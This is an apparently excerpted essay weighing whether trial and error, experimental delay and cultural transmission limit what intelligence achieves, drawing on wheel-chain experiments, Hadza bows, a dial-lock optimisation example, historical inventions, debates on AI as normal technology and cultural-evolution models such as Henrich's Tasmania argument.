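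The objection from trial and error combines two claims, and someone could easily accept one and reject the other. The first is that people often improve things without knowing why the improvements work, and then credit understanding for what luck and persistence achieved. The second is that even a perfect theorist has to wait for results. A drug company that understood every protein in the body, for example, would still have to wait years to find out whether its patients lived longer.

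### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the claim about knowledge its classic form in 1960, when he proposed that creative thought works much as evolution does. A thinker produces variants, tests them, and remembers the ones that pass. Campbell called the variation "blind" because the thinker doesn't know beforehand which variants will succeed. Blind variation need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind because it covers the whole sky whether or not an aeroplane is there.

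People rarely guess as blindly as that. A plumber looking for a leak starts by checking the likely places. Francis Heylighen, who defends Campbell's theory in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, agrees that people usually have some idea of what will work. But he attributes this knowledge to earlier trial and error, and he assumes that every informed guess has a similar history.

He may be right, but the origin of an ability doesn't determine how it works. Engineers could design a calculator entirely by trial and error and it would still do long division. Likewise, natural selection may have produced the brain through blind trials, but the brain need not think that way. People who have the relevant knowledge can skip the trials that produced it.

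The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton thought the dispute had lasted for half a century partly because neither side had defined "blind". His paper *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* describes each idea by how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it proved and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. This usefully makes blindness a matter of degree. Simonton concludes that the more "sighted" an idea is, the less creative it is. This is almost true by definition, because few people would call an idea creative if its success was certain from the start. It also leaves open how good a person's first guesses are, which intelligence would affect.

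Gabora (2013) objects to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts on rivals that face much the same test. But when an artist draws a series of sketches, each sketch changes the artist's idea of what the picture needs, so the next one faces a different test. The artist can learn what to look for from a failed sketch, and Campbell's three steps don't obviously account for that.

### The wheel experiment

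In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that seemed to show technology improving without understanding. They asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. The students formed 14 chains of five, and each student had five tries. Everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money for the speed of their own wheels and the next person's, so they had a reason to pass on good arrangements.

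The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and how good a start it gets. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, for the same reason that skaters spin faster with their arms pulled in. Weights further out at the top and on the downhill side give it a better start. These goals conflict, so the fastest wheel is a compromise. After their five tries, the students were shown ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win, or that there would be no difference.

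The first students in the chains finished with wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, and the fastest possible wheel would have managed about 154. Scores for understanding hardly changed, going from 4.60 out of 10 for the first students to 4.47 for the fifth. Random guessing would have scored about 3.3.

The researchers then ran another 14 chains in which each student also wrote a short theory for the next one. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors that mattered. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about it and worse on questions about the other, apparently because the theory had narrowed what they tried. Derex and his colleagues concluded that highly optimised technology can emerge without an accurate understanding of how it works.

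However, the students had some intuition about what would work. They tended to put the extra weight where it would help the wheel start, and Derex's team said such intuitions had certainly sped up the improvement. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who had no part in the study, praised the experiment but pointed out that imperfect understanding is still understanding. Each chain made only 25 tries among 20,736 arrangements. Getting so close to the best wheel in so few tries suggests that the students guessed well, that the task was forgiving, or both.

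### Did the wheel-builders really learn nothing?

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, saw the 2019 paper while writing an article that argued nearly the opposite. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he recalls noticing with his colleagues that "no difference" was never the right answer in the test. A student who expected the three possible answers to be right equally often would have chosen it about three times in ten and been wrong each time. This flaw would have lowered scores throughout the chain, so it cannot by itself explain why they stayed flat, but it would have made a small rise harder to detect.

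In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rebuilt wheel and two longer tests that left out the "no difference" option. They also tested a control group who had never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. Osiurak calls the ability behind this understanding technical reasoning, a largely wordless grasp of how physical objects behave that people can transfer between situations. A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, gave participants partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. The results support the view that people partly reconstruct a design from their sense of how it works instead of simply copying it.

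A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). As before, the wheels got faster. The team also graded the participants' written theories, which improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the multiple-choice test had no clear relationship with the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was flawed from the start, because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

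The flat scores of 2019 are therefore much weaker evidence than they first appeared. But the later results do not prove that understanding made the wheels faster, because someone who inherits a fast wheel can also work out a good theory by looking at where its weights are. Separating the two explanations would require giving some chains a correct theory and others a fast wheel. Högberg and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much about the distant past from the task. Participants moved sliders on a computer screen, and some were surprised to find a real wheel in front of them.

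The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Derex and Boyd have replied that they never denied that reasoning plays a role in building up technology. They emphasise the time and energy people would need to acquire skills if they couldn't learn from others.

### When tinkering stalls

Selection works on whatever people try, and a bad theory can stop them from trying the right thing. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026), Saral, Singh, Derex and colleagues asked 480 people to feed nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 units, yellow 6 and red 10, and the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient. Half the participants saw only grey plants, and over four generations their scores rose and their costs fell.

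The other half saw the same field with coloured plants, and their scores did not rise significantly. Many of them matched the nutrients to the flowers, giving red nutrient to red flowers and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. They also experimented less. Only 52 per cent of their solutions were unique, against 78 per cent when the plants were grey. They did this even though they could see their scores after every try. A random element did make the scores less reliable.

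The result weakens the idea that trial and error reliably finds good solutions even when nobody understands the problem. But it also counts against the idea that thinking helps, because the theories people invented made things worse. An experimenter who ignored the colours and varied one nutrient at a time would have escaped the trap, but that takes a particular kind of thinking, and few people seem to have done it spontaneously.

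Knowing why a technique works should matter most when conditions change. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, Cathal O'Madagain and Michael Tomasello argue that someone who has only copied a technique will often be unable to adapt it if the usual materials run out. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) studied this with a fishing game in which 1,093 players left advice for the next generation. In half of the groups, each bait tended to catch the same fish in every generation, and 95.5 per cent of the final messages mentioned bait while only 23.6 per cent mentioned fish. In the other half, the baits swapped fish every generation, and 78.7 per cent of the final messages mentioned which fish to aim for.

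Groups in a changing world passed on goals and causes more often, even though nobody had told them that the world was changing. But performance improved significantly only in the stable groups, perhaps because players in the other groups kept passing on outdated facts about bait. A player who knew why the baits swapped could have done better, but players had no way to find out.

### What bow-makers know

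Laboratory wheels are a poor substitute for tools that people depend on, so Jacob Harris, working with Boyd and the anthropologist Brian Wood, studied the Hadza of Tanzania, who hunt with bows. Harris wanted to know what part causal knowledge plays in making the bows, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). A bow is much harder to design than the wheel because its length, thickness, wood and string all affect one another.

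The Hadza bow-makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. The researchers found no significant evidence that some makers knew much more than the rest, or that older men knew more than younger ones. Boyd concluded that complex technology can evolve with only partial causal understanding. Harris added, in SpaceWar's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, that certain key features were more likely to be associated with causal knowledge, and that the two theories of how technology evolves don't necessarily exclude each other.

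This is better evidence for the sceptics than the wheel, because the bows are real and work well. Its main weakness is that the men inherited their design. Most people who can change a bicycle tyre couldn't explain why a bicycle stays upright, but we can infer little from this about what its inventors understood. The study shows that a community can maintain a good bow design without fully understanding it, which makes it plausible that earlier makers also improved the design without fully understanding it.

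The first bow is harder to explain by trial and error. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, by Derex, compares it with the spear-thrower, a stick that lengthens the hunter's arm. Both use leverage, but a bow also stores energy in bent wood. Hunters could improve spear-throwers for a thousand years without getting closer to a bow, because a little springiness doesn't make a spear-thrower more useful. An accident, perhaps a child playing with a branch, could have shown what bent wood does, but someone had to see that it could be used for throwing.

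### A lock with ten dials

A lock with ten dials, each with ten positions, has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible settings. If nothing happens until all ten dials are right, a thief who tries one setting per second will need up to 317 years. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 10 × 10 = 100 tries, which takes less than two minutes.

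John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks most difficult problems resemble the lock. In *Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization*, he considers problems with many dimensions, or things that someone could change independently. He illustrates blind search with a bacterium that swims in a random direction, keeps going if conditions improve and otherwise tries another direction. On a slope with a thousand dimensions, only one direction leads straight downhill, and the 999 at right angles to it are flat. Someone who tried all thousand in turn would waste 99.9 per cent of the effort.

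One reader pointed out that changing everything slightly works better than changing one thing at a time. A step in a random direction usually includes a little of the useful direction, so with $n$ dimensions the useful share of the effort is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. For a thousand dimensions, that is about 3 per cent. Wentworth agreed with the mathematics but replied that it applies only when small changes take little effort to test. A bacterium uses less effort when it moves a shorter distance, but a bridge-builder has to build a whole bridge to test even a small change.

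His remedy is to divide the problem into parts that have little effect on one another. If one strut in a bridge fails under load, an engineer who knows how the load travels will strengthen that strut, while someone working blindly might change hundreds of others first.

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that anyone has to understand it. Suppose the lock loosens a little for every dial that is right. A thief who knows nothing about dials turns one at random to a new position, keeps the change if the lock feels looser, and otherwise turns it back. Starting with every dial wrong, this thief needs about 260 tries on average to open the lock. That is more than the methodical thief needs, but far fewer than ten billion. Selection works on the separate parts without anybody having to identify them, much as natural selection improved eyes and livers at the same time.

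The sceptic's answer depends on the lock loosening a little each time a single dial is set correctly. Suppose instead that the dials work in pairs, and the lock loosens only when both dials in a pair are right. The blind thief will soon be stuck, because correcting one dial of a pair usually makes no difference and the thief turns it back.

| What the lock reveals | How the thief searches | Tries needed |
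|---|---|---|
| Only whether it is open | Any method | Up to 10,000,000,000 |
| Whether each dial is right | One dial at a time | Up to 100 |
| How many dials are right | Random changes, keeping improvements | About 260 on average |
| Whether each pair is right | One pair at a time, knowing the pairs | Up to 500 |
| How many pairs are right | Random changes to one dial, keeping improvements | Usually never opens |

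The thief could escape by changing two dials at once, and a patient enough tinkerer might eventually try that. But the number of combinations grows quickly as more parts have to be right together. Understanding helps most when there are no partial successes to guide the search. The wheel in Lille was the opposite case, because almost any sensible change to a weight immediately altered the speed.

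Cook (2024), in *On greedy algorithms and rodeo clowns*, gives an apparent counterexample to Wentworth. Engineers train neural networks, which can involve something like a billion dimensions, by repeatedly taking whatever small step improves the result most. This method could in theory get stuck where every small step makes things worse, but that is unlikely because all the dimensions would have to block progress at the same point. The example shows that people can find a solution step by step without understanding it. But the search isn't blind, because the training program calculates which direction improves the result for every dimension at once. Someone building a bridge or a bow can't make such a calculation without a theory of bridges or bows.

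Another of Wentworth's readers insisted that people learn by trial and error how to divide up a problem, so all reasoning comes down to trial and error. Wentworth agreed that people use trial and error on the parts, but said that they also have to work out how the parts fit together, and that this is a different activity. He also conceded that blind search is reasonable for anyone with an accurate simulator that takes little time or money to run, as some chip designers have. Somebody still has to build the simulator and decide what counts as a good chip.

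### Wings, ammonia and radio

The gliders that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than the brothers had expected from published figures. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, and used it to test as many as 200 miniature wings. They didn't know beforehand which shape would work best, so this part of the work was trial and error. But they reasoned that a small wing in a box would behave enough like a large wing in the sky to be worth testing, which let them do in minutes a test that had required a trip to the coast of North Carolina. They also designed a balance that gave useful readings even when the speed of the air varied.

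They had also divided the problem into wings, control and power, as Wentworth recommends. When they needed a propeller, they reasoned that it was a wing moving in a circle, and calculated its shape from their wind-tunnel results. Without that idea, they would have had to start a new round of guessing.

The search for an ammonia catalyst is a better case for the sceptics. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia at high pressure, but his best catalysts were osmium, which was very scarce, and uranium. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch and his team looked for a cheaper one and had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances by 1912. A piece of Swedish iron ore worked surprisingly well, so they guessed that its impurities were helping and began testing iron with added impurities. The mixture they settled on was mostly iron, with small amounts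 of additives such as aluminium oxide and potassium. Chemists needed several more decades to work out in detail what happens on the catalyst's surface.

Even here, the chemists knew from theory where to look. Four molecules of gas become two when ammonia forms, so high pressure favours it, and they could calculate roughly how much ammonia to expect at each temperature and pressure. At ordinary pressure, the successful catalyst would have produced so little ammonia that someone searching without theory might well have discarded it. Mittasch's team found the catalyst mostly by trial and error, but Haber and his colleagues had worked out the conditions by reasoning.

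Radio began with a theory. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism implied that electrical disturbances should travel through space as waves, at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz built equipment to produce and detect such waves and succeeded in the late 1880s. The inventor David Hughes had already detected them by accident in 1879, when he noticed that sparks from one device made a noise in a telephone some distance away. The experts he showed it to mistook it for a familiar effect, and he dropped the subject. Trial and error had produced the discovery first, but nobody there recognised it, because they didn't connect it with Maxwell's theory.

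Trial and error then produced a result that the theory had not predicted. Guglielmo Marconi increased the range of his equipment largely by experimenting with taller aerials and connections to the ground. In December 1901 he reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic, although many physicists expected the waves to travel in straight lines and disappear into space. Those physicists had not allowed for a layer of the upper atmosphere that sends the waves back down.

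We can't infer from three successful inventions what share of all invention is guesswork. Other examples would give a different impression, since many early drugs came from luck followed by testing. But in each of these three cases, understanding reduced the number of things worth trying or helped people recognize what they had found, though they still had to discover a good deal by trying.

### Waiting for the results

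Kelly's essay responds to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders some proteins by email and has a working nanodevice within days. He objects that cells grow at their own pace. He says that thinking can't reveal how a cell ages if nobody has collected the data, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than real life, but somebody has to check their results against it. Kelly still expects a super AI to speed up science and ask questions no human would.

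Kelly understates how much can come from reading. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others described poor blood flow in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that makes fingers turn white in the cold. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a later clinical trial found some benefit. A machine that had read everything could presumably find many more such connections. But Kelly's main point still holds, because the treatment had to be tested in a trial.

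The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Both improve through repeated practice and correction, but the cars took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people, so developers had to expand testing cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy. They also note that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it on the job, one workplace at a time.

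The delay continues after the invention. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until they rearranged whole factories around production lines. They had to learn how to do this by experimenting. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

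This is a strong argument against a transformation within days, but the length of the delay depends on how many tests understanding can replace. Suppose a laboratory runs ten year-long trials, one after another, and spends a month thinking before each, so the project takes 130 months. A machine that thought instantly but chose trials no better than the researchers did would save ten months, while one that thought at human speed but chose well enough to succeed on the third trial would save 91. Kelly is right that faster thinking alone achieves little here. Better thinking could achieve a great deal, though the project would still take at least the year needed for the successful trial.

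More laboratories could also run the ten trials at the same time, which would shorten the project without anyone thinking better. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow experiments on people to multiply that fast. Their answer is partly a prediction about politics. Governments relaxed some usual procedures during the Covid-19 pandemic and might do so again if an AI had a good record of proposing effective treatments.

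In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks what would change his mind and distinguishes the time it takes to collect data from people's reluctance to be test subjects. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* summarizes her proposed tests as whether AI products can develop quickly with little real-world testing and little data from the field in question. According to a discussion of *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. However, mistakes in booking travel are much less dangerous than mistakes in surgery, so even a perfect assistant would do little to weaken the argument about medicine.

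### Trying another plan

Byrnes's reply to Opinion #6 doesn't deal with trial and error separately, but his definition of AGI includes trying another plan when one fails, which implies an answer. By that definition, skilful trial and error uses intelligence, so the Wrights were using it when they tested wings as well as when they designed a propeller by calculation. An AGI could also run experiments, including building wind tunnels to do so.

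The objection fails if it treats trial and error as an alternative to intelligence, because people can be good or bad at choosing what to try, designing tests that take little time or money, noticing why a trial failed and knowing when to give up. Kelly's objection is different, because he accepts that machines may be very intelligent and still expects them to have to wait for the results of experiments.

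It also doesn't fully answer a sceptic who thinks that the improvement happens between people and not in anyone's head. Derex's students each made five modest attempts, and the wheel got much better over a chain of five students. But the 2019 experiment never gave one student all 25 tries, so we can't tell whether the improvement required five people or just more practice.

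## The objection that groups and culture produce human achievement

The anthropologist Robert Boyd, who helped design the wheel experiment, thinks most human know-how built up in much the same way, by passing from one person to the next. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People manage it by copying others, and over many generations small improvements add up to techniques that no individual could have invented.

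They ask readers to imagine themselves alone in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik, who lived there, made parkas from the skins of caribou they killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They had no trees to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find a breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that seals still used it, and cover most of it up again. He then stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until a scrap of down placed over the hole moved. A newcomer without a teacher would have to discover all this, and much more, before freezing or starving.

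Ice trapped the two ships of Sir John Franklin's British expedition at King William Island in 1846, with a large library and a three-year supply of food on board. When food ran short, the crew set off on foot, and all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

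Franklin's failure is an imperfect test of what intelligence can do, because he had brought more than a hundred men to a place where people lived in small groups, and lead from their food tins may have made them ill. Amundsen's success supports the case for intelligence as well as for culture, because his crew learned in two winters what the Netsilik had built up over centuries. A chimpanzee could spend its whole life among the Netsilik without learning to sew a parka. Copying such skills takes considerable mental ability, and part of the disagreement is about whether to call that ability intelligence.

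The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better example for Boyd and colleagues. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors remembered these things and had every reason to want them, since the streams were full of fish that they could not catch efficiently. But they went without for about 40 years, until migrants from Baffin Island showed them how to make them again. These were ordinary human adults who knew the solution existed and roughly what it looked like, and they still couldn't reinvent it. (They were also few in number and short of food, which can't have left much time for experiments.)

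### Removing the poison from manioc

Henrich's most famous example is manioc, or cassava, a starchy root. Its bitter varieties grow well in poor soil, partly because they contain compounds that release cyanide, which keeps insects away and can poison people. Henrich discusses them in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, and the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of the chapter.

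The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink. The fibre and starch have to stand for two more days before anyone bakes and eats them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent the vomiting and diarrhoea that soon follow a meal of raw manioc. But it would leave enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage or leg paralysis after years of eating it. Henrich imagines a self-reliant mother who decides that the procedure is meant to remove the bitterness and drops every step that doesn't affect the taste. She gains hours each day for her children, but years later the family falls ill. She would probably never connect the illness with the manioc, because other people's processing works and she has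 rarely if ever seen a case of poisoning. Henrich concludes that her family would have done better if she had trusted tradition over her own reasoning.

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, offer a more ordinary explanation. The laborious early steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, which are benefits anyone can notice. The last step, which removes the final traces of cyanide, only requires waiting. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did much of the original research on Tukanoan manioc, whether waiting changes the taste. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a particular woman's bread turned out. So the Tukanoans may let the mixture stand to improve the bread's taste and texture, as bakers elsewhere do when they let dough rise.

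This doesn't entirely answer Henrich's example. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans might like sour bread only because they grew up with it, so the habit may have come before the taste. To test this, Mercier and Morin suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures to see which they prefer. If the taste explanation is right, the bread is safe by luck, because people left the mixture to sit to improve its flavour, without thinking about goitre.

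Cassava reached Africa only in the seventeenth century, without instructions for making it safe to eat. BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* attributes the poisoning that still occurs there to shortcuts by people whose cultural learning is incomplete. In parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a diet of bitter cassava is linked to konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs, and *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes lower cognitive performance even in children there who don't have konzo. If three or four centuries of individual intelligence have not solved the problem, that looks like a good argument for Henrich.

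But hunger, rather than ignorance, may explain some cassava poisoning. A reader of Mercier and Morin's post quoted the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. The people there had always known that cassava needed three days of processing. After a terrible harvest they sold their processed cassava at a high price, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the field. A forum comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, adds that Amazonian peoples might have evolved some resistance to cyanide, though the commenter calls this purely conjectural. The commenter also thinks the processing technique more likely came from careful observation and conscious teaching than from blind copying.

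Henrich is right that a tradition can protect people who don't know what it protects them from. The manioc case gives much less evidence about how the tradition began. Nobody recorded whether the first person to grate and soak the root did it by accident, out of hunger or because she had noticed that soaking made other bitter plants edible. We also know how much cyanide each step removes because Dufour and her colleagues studied it, not because the tradition continued for longer. Henrich could fairly add that they learned how to measure it from other people.

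He goes further and suggests that understanding can sometimes do harm. His example is the Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador, who chose where to hunt by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so a hunter who keeps returning to places where he has had luck becomes predictable. The cracks were more or less random, so following them may have corrected that mistake. A Naskapi who stopped believing in the bones would have gone back to his hunches and perhaps caught less. But this applies only to partial understanding, because a hunter who knew why the bones worked could have drawn lots instead.

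### Did reasoning come first?

Steven Pinker gives individual thought a much larger role. *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) develops an idea that John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987. Almost everything animals eat is part of another living thing, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. A predator normally has to evolve a way past each defence over many generations. People can use their intuitive grasp of physics, living things and other minds to think of one too quickly for the prey to adapt. On this account, humans specialise in reasoning about causes, which works in almost any habitat.

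Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon saw among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters had found a burrow, filled it with smoke and blocked its other exits. They listened for the animal and dug several holes without finding it. Then one of them tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others put their ears to the ground and marked where they heard the knot. He pulled the vine out and laid it on the ground along the line of the tunnel. They dug at the mark and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

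A hunter who merely copied successful hunters, without knowing why their methods worked, would not know to do this after several failed holes. But we can't tell from the story whether the man invented the trick that day or had learned it from an uncle, and Pinker himself says some of the reasoning in the hunt was inherited and some improvised.

Pinker considers "general intelligence" meaningless, but he still credits people with this open-ended ability, which he would say has several parts. Each intuitive theory evolved for its own subject, and people apply it to new subjects by metaphor, as when they say a meeting "went from" three o'clock to four. They can use the same mental machinery to think about an object moving through space and a changing quantity, and in Pinker's view that made science possible.

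Pinker thinks that reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together, not that reasoning came first and culture followed. Each made the others more valuable. Know-how is unusually easy to share, since a woman who teaches her neighbour to fish can still fish. But he denies that anyone needs a special theory of cultural evolution beyond what people ordinarily call history.

Boyd and colleagues wrote their paper partly as an answer to Pinker. His side treats copying as a way to save effort, because once one person has worked something out, everyone else can learn it more easily. The paper's most interesting point is the mathematical result that, in simple evolutionary models, this kind of copying makes the population no better adapted.

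Suppose that the right technique for current conditions yields 10 units of food and that working it out uses up 2. People who learn for themselves always end up with 8. Copiers use up nothing, and get 10 if the technique is still right and nothing if conditions have changed since somebody worked it out. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have just learned, so they might be right 95 per cent of the time and average 9.5. That is more than the learners get, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 80 per cent of the time, because they then average 8, the same as the learners. The whole population now averages 8, as it did before anyone copied.

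Boyd and colleagues infer that copying helped humanity only because it did more than save effort. People can copy when a problem is hard and think for themselves when it is easy. They can start from a fairly good bow and improve it slightly, which is far easier than designing one from nothing. They can also compare several teachers and combine the best features of each. A man who copies the bow of the best bow-maker in the camp and the sinew-plaiting of the best hunter next door may, without inventing anything himself, end up with a better bow than either of them.

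Their account of the kayak in West Greenland shows how this can happen. Once the Inuit had guns, they found that a kayak veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not help, and then fixed a half-submerged board to the stern to imitate a European ship's rudder. The board was noisy and its fastenings failed. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but their rudders were even worse, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. In that position the boards kept the kayak steady, and over the next 50 years hunters improved them into a proper keel.

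The decisive step was an accident, as Boyd and colleagues say. But before it, Reimer had seen that steadiness was the problem, tried one solution, given it up and borrowed another from a different kind of vessel. The younger men also had to notice that their hidden boards worked. Even if this is cultural evolution without inventive genius, it involved a good deal of thinking.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Boyd and colleagues say that sophisticated, flexible cognition is important too. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a paper from the same school, gives individual learning and creativity a key role and argues that relatively weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can outdo a single genius. The two sides disagree about which ability sets humans apart. Pinker says it is reasoning about causes,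 together with language and cooperation. Boyd and colleagues reply that reasoning varies gradually from opossums to monkeys to chimpanzees, while the ability to learn from others is much greater in people than in chimpanzees.

### Apes and toddlers

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology looked for that jump. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as following a reward as it moved between cups, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding what a person was trying to do or getting a toy or food out of a tube by copying a demonstration.

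If humans simply had more general ability, the children should have outscored the apes on every task. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, and orangutans about 59 per cent. Chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time and both kinds of ape only about a third of the time. Herrmann's group concluded that children first develop special skills for learning from other people, then use them to build the rest of their abilities.

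The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the comparison was unfair because a human experimenter tested everyone, so only the children were reading the gestures of their own species. That matters most for the social tasks, where the gap appeared. The study also tested children at only one age. By the age of ten they will be far ahead of any chimpanzee at physical problems, and the experiment can't show how much of that lead comes from teaching and how much from a brain that takes longer to mature.

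Experiments on imitation agree with Herrmann's results. When an adult opens a puzzle box with a mixture of useful and pointless actions, children tend to copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones and so reach the reward more efficiently. Boyd and colleagues think copying everything is better for humans, because human techniques, such as preparing manioc, contain steps that no learner can see the reason for.

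The toddler results are awkward for both sides of the dispute about general intelligence. They count against the idea that people do better than apes because they start with more general reasoning ability. But working out what another person is trying to do, and then doing it with different hands and tools, is an individual ability. Byrnes's theory doesn't require the difference between humans and apes to be one of reasoning power. He could attribute it to a drive in the steering subsystem that makes children find other people worth watching.

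### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich proposed in 2004 that the size of a group can decide whether it keeps its technology. In his model, each of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Copying is hard, so the most common result falls short of the teacher by an amount $a$. Results also vary, by an amount that depends on $b$, and now and then a lucky or clever learner surpasses the teacher. From one generation to the next, the average skill changes by

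$$\Delta \bar{z} = -a + b\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

The equation has a term with $N$ because the best member of a larger group will probably be better. In the skewed distribution that Henrich chose, the best of $N$ people is above the average by about $b \ln N$. The next generation starts from that level and loses $a$. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution, where a few very good results pull the average slightly above the most common result.

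Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel, which happens when $\ln N = a/b - 0.577$. For $a/b = 9$, that gives $N = e^{8.423}$, or about 4,550 learners. If $b$ is 1 unit and $a$ is 9, a group of 4,000 loses about 0.13 units of skill per generation, while a group of 5,000 gains about 0.09. A harder skill has a larger $a/b$ and needs many more people to maintain it.

| Difficulty of copying ($a/b$) | Learners needed to keep the skill |
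|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 616 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |
| 11 | about 33,600 |

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the several thousand people living there had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians. Archaeologists had found bone tools in older layers but not in recent ones, and had also found signs that the Tasmanians had stopped eating fish. Henrich suggested that isolation had left too few learners to sustain the harder skills. On his account, the decline would eventually stop, because simpler techniques are easier to copy and a few thousand people are enough to sustain them.

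If he was right, people with normal brains lost technology because there were too few of them, which would be very strong evidence that achievement depends on groups.

Krist Vaesen and three colleagues criticized the model in 2016. They argued that it links population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The link depends heavily on the assumption that everyone copies the best person. If children instead learn from their own parents, as they often do in small societies, they start on average from average skill. The $b \ln N$ term then disappears, and the change is $-a + 0.577b$ whatever the population. With $a/b = 9$, a nation of ten million would lose the skill as fast as a band of 20.

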